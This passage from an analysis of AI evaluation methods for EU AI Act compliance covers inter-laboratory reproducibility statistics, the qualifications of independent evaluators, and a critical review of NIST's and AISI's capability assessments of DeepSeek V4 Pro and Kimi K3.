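ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory that declares a product within a limit to document its decision rule and take account of the risk of a wrong verdict. ILAC's guidance on guard bands builds on this requirement. But the standard covers testing of every kind, so it doesn't help an evaluator choose AI benchmarks or harnesses. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act, but the Commission's original request to them concerned high-risk AI systems, a separate category from general-purpose models.

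### Repeating the test in another laboratory

A second laboratory can recalculate the result from the item-level scores to find errors in the analysis, and regrade the saved responses to find errors in grading. Neither check requires access to the models, so the AI Office could ask for both routinely. Rerunning the models in the same harness can reveal settings missing from the report. Running them in a newly built harness shows how much the conclusion depends on the original one.

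Two laboratories will rarely measure exactly the same difference between two models. To find out whether chance explains the disagreement, a reviewer can divide it by its standard error:

*z* = (*d*₁ − *d*₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the differences the two laboratories measured. If both used the same items, the choice of items can't explain the disagreement, so the standard errors should include only variation between runs. Suppose one laboratory finds the candidate 1 point ahead and the other finds it 4 points ahead. The next table uses the earlier 500-item example, in which variation between runs contributed 1.2 points to the standard error of 2.0.

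| Design | Standard error in each laboratory | *z* | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different items, one run each | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.29 |
| Same items, one run each | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.08 |
| Same items, nine runs each | 0.4 | 5.3 | Below 0.0001 |

With nine runs of the same items, chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the 3-point difference, so the laboratories probably tested or graded the models differently. Until they find the cause, the AI Office should treat the 3 points as a possible bias and add them to the upper bound.

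In July 2026, the UK's AISI and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for scores on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 averaged 32.2%, compared with 76.2% for the leading US models.

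K3 did not gain full control of the target on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading US models did so on 20. By the rule of three, K3's true rate on similar tasks could be as high as 7%. K3 completed "The Last Ones", the simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from 0.3% to 45%.

The two institutes reported joint scores, so the assessment doesn't show how much their results would have differed if each had tested K3 separately. They could have measured this by running part of the test independently before pooling the data. Their separate estimates for another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, differ, as the review below describes.

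### External and embedded evaluators

The AI Office is developing a system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should know the field they are testing, have the skills to assess systemic risk, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence, and the AI Office says its current views may change.

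Financial independence matters particularly for claims of similarity, because an evaluator who hopes for more work from a provider has an incentive to find two models alike. A fixed margin and a minimum sample size would make it harder to act on that incentive, so they would usefully supplement the scores for independence.

The AI Office is also considering *embedded evaluation*, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop for January 2027. When reviewing a comparison, these evaluators could look for discarded runs, confirm when the provider wrote its plan, and check the reference model's test results against records of real use.

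Working closely with a provider may also make evaluators less independent. The AI Office asks whether evaluators should rotate or observe a cooling-off period, what they may publish, and on what grounds a provider could redact or delay a report. It suggests that a report could state what the provider redacted and whether that affects the conclusions. In a comparison of two models, a provider might have good reasons to redact attack prompts, but hardly any to redact the margin, the number of items or the counts of disagreements.

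Because the "similarly safe" exemption removes the need for external evaluation, the AI Office may be the first outside party to check the comparison that supports it.

### A review of NIST's DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) concludes that the model is about eight months behind the frontier, is the most capable Chinese model CAISI has evaluated, and is more cost-efficient than other models of similar capability. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

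| Domain and benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software: SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software: PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science: FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science: GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning: ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
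| Mathematics: OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics: PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics: SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Combined index, with 95% interval | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

The index comes from a simple form of item response theory in which a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the model's capability and the task's difficulty. A 200-point lead roughly triples the odds of solving any task. The five domains have equal weight.

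The results are strong evidence that V4 is less capable than GPT-5.5. The gap is 460 points, with an interval of about 420 to 500 if the two errors are independent. V4 tied with GPT-5.5 on one benchmark and scored lower on the rest.

The comparison with Opus 4.6 depends more on the domain. Opus leads by 199 points, which implies that its odds of success are about three times V4's on every task. But V4 scored higher on FrontierScience and all three mathematics benchmarks, and an index that gives each model a single capability value can't represent that pattern. On raw scores, Opus leads by 7.7 points if each domain counts equally and by 4.8 if each benchmark does. In a decision under Article 51, V4 would fall short of GPT-5.5. If the Commission also counted Opus 4.6 among the most advanced models, it would have to decide whether matching Opus in two domains is enough.

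NIST calls V4 and GPT-5.4 mini similar without stating a margin. V4 is 51 points ahead, with an interval from about −3 to +105 under the same assumption of independence. At the upper end, V4's odds of solving a task would be 1.8 times GPT-5.4 mini's. The evaluation therefore doesn't establish similarity unless a difference that large is unimportant.

Sample sizes are the weakest part of the published results. NIST gives the number of items only for CTF-Archive-Diamond, which has 285 hacking challenges, and gives intervals only for the index. V4's cyber score is an estimate from a subset of those challenges, and NIST doesn't report how many it used. If V4 had attempted all 285, its 14-point deficit to Opus would have a margin of error of about 8 points. If it had attempted only 50, the margin would be about 14 points. This is V4's only cyber score in the table, and cyber has a fifth of the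 weight in the index.

NIST mostly controlled the test conditions well. It used the same agent software and token budgets for every model, and DeepSeek's recommended settings for V4. It ran V4 on cloud-based processors and reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond to rule out configuration errors. That check might not reveal a fault in tool use, which the cyber and software tests require. The International Network warns that models are particularly likely to run in a degraded state when evaluators host them. But V4 scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, which also requires tools, so a serious fault is unlikely.

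V4 had a budget of 1 million weighted tokens for each cyber task, while Kimi K3 could use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt at "The Last Ones". NIST's result is therefore weak evidence of what V4 could do for an attacker willing to pay for many more tokens.

V4 trails Opus by 14 to 17 points on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond but by at most 5 on the other six benchmarks. NIST kept PortBench private, and the ARC-AGI-2 tasks are not public either, so the larger gaps may be due to DeepSeek tuning V4 to public benchmarks. However, GPT-5.4 mini shows much the same pattern on the eight benchmarks it completed. The benchmarks with large gaps may instead be harder and so separate strong models better. Testing the models on new items similar to the public ones would help distinguish the two explanations.

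### Eight months behind, or four, or two

The eight-month estimate has no interval. If V4 is level with GPT-5, as NIST says, the frontier rose by about 460 points in eight months, or 58 points a month. The 28-point uncertainty in V4's index is then equivalent to about half a month.

The choice of tests matters much more. DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with models released about two months earlier. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that AISI puts V4 level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI's estimate covers only cyber tasks, but this probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because NIST found V4 comparatively weak at cyber. A fair summary is that V4 was several months behind, and that the number depends on the tests and on how the evaluator defines the frontier.

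The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* criticises the evaluation, suggesting that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It also notes that an index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap between US and Chinese models, while CAISI's chart shows a widening one. NIST claims only that the US tends to lead by about eight months. To show that the gap is widening, NIST would need an interval for the difference between the two trends, which it doesn't give.

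A possible motive doesn't show that the results are wrong, but it is a good reason to ask for item-level data and the original plan. NIST states that it committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance. Publishing a dated copy of that commitment would let others confirm it, which matters more because the set changes between evaluations. For an earlier Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, NIST used different cyber benchmarks and tested software engineering only with SWE-bench Verified. Outsiders can already rerun the public benchmarks on V4 because its parameters can be downloaded.

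NIST also published a finding in DeepSeek's favour. Its earlier report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, had found DeepSeek's models behind US ones on cost. But DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive across the seven. NIST left out PortBench because NIST's cost method can't handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini's run.

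The claim that V4 is more cost-efficient than "other models of similar capability" is too broad, because GPT-5.4 mini was the only US model that met NIST's criteria for the comparison. The calculation also covers only tasks both models solved, so it leaves out money spent on failed attempts. If each model were equally likely to be cheaper on any given benchmark, there would be a 23% chance that V4 was cheaper on at least five of the seven. The data support the claim that V4 is cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on most of these benchmarks, but they are weak evidence that it is cheaper in general.
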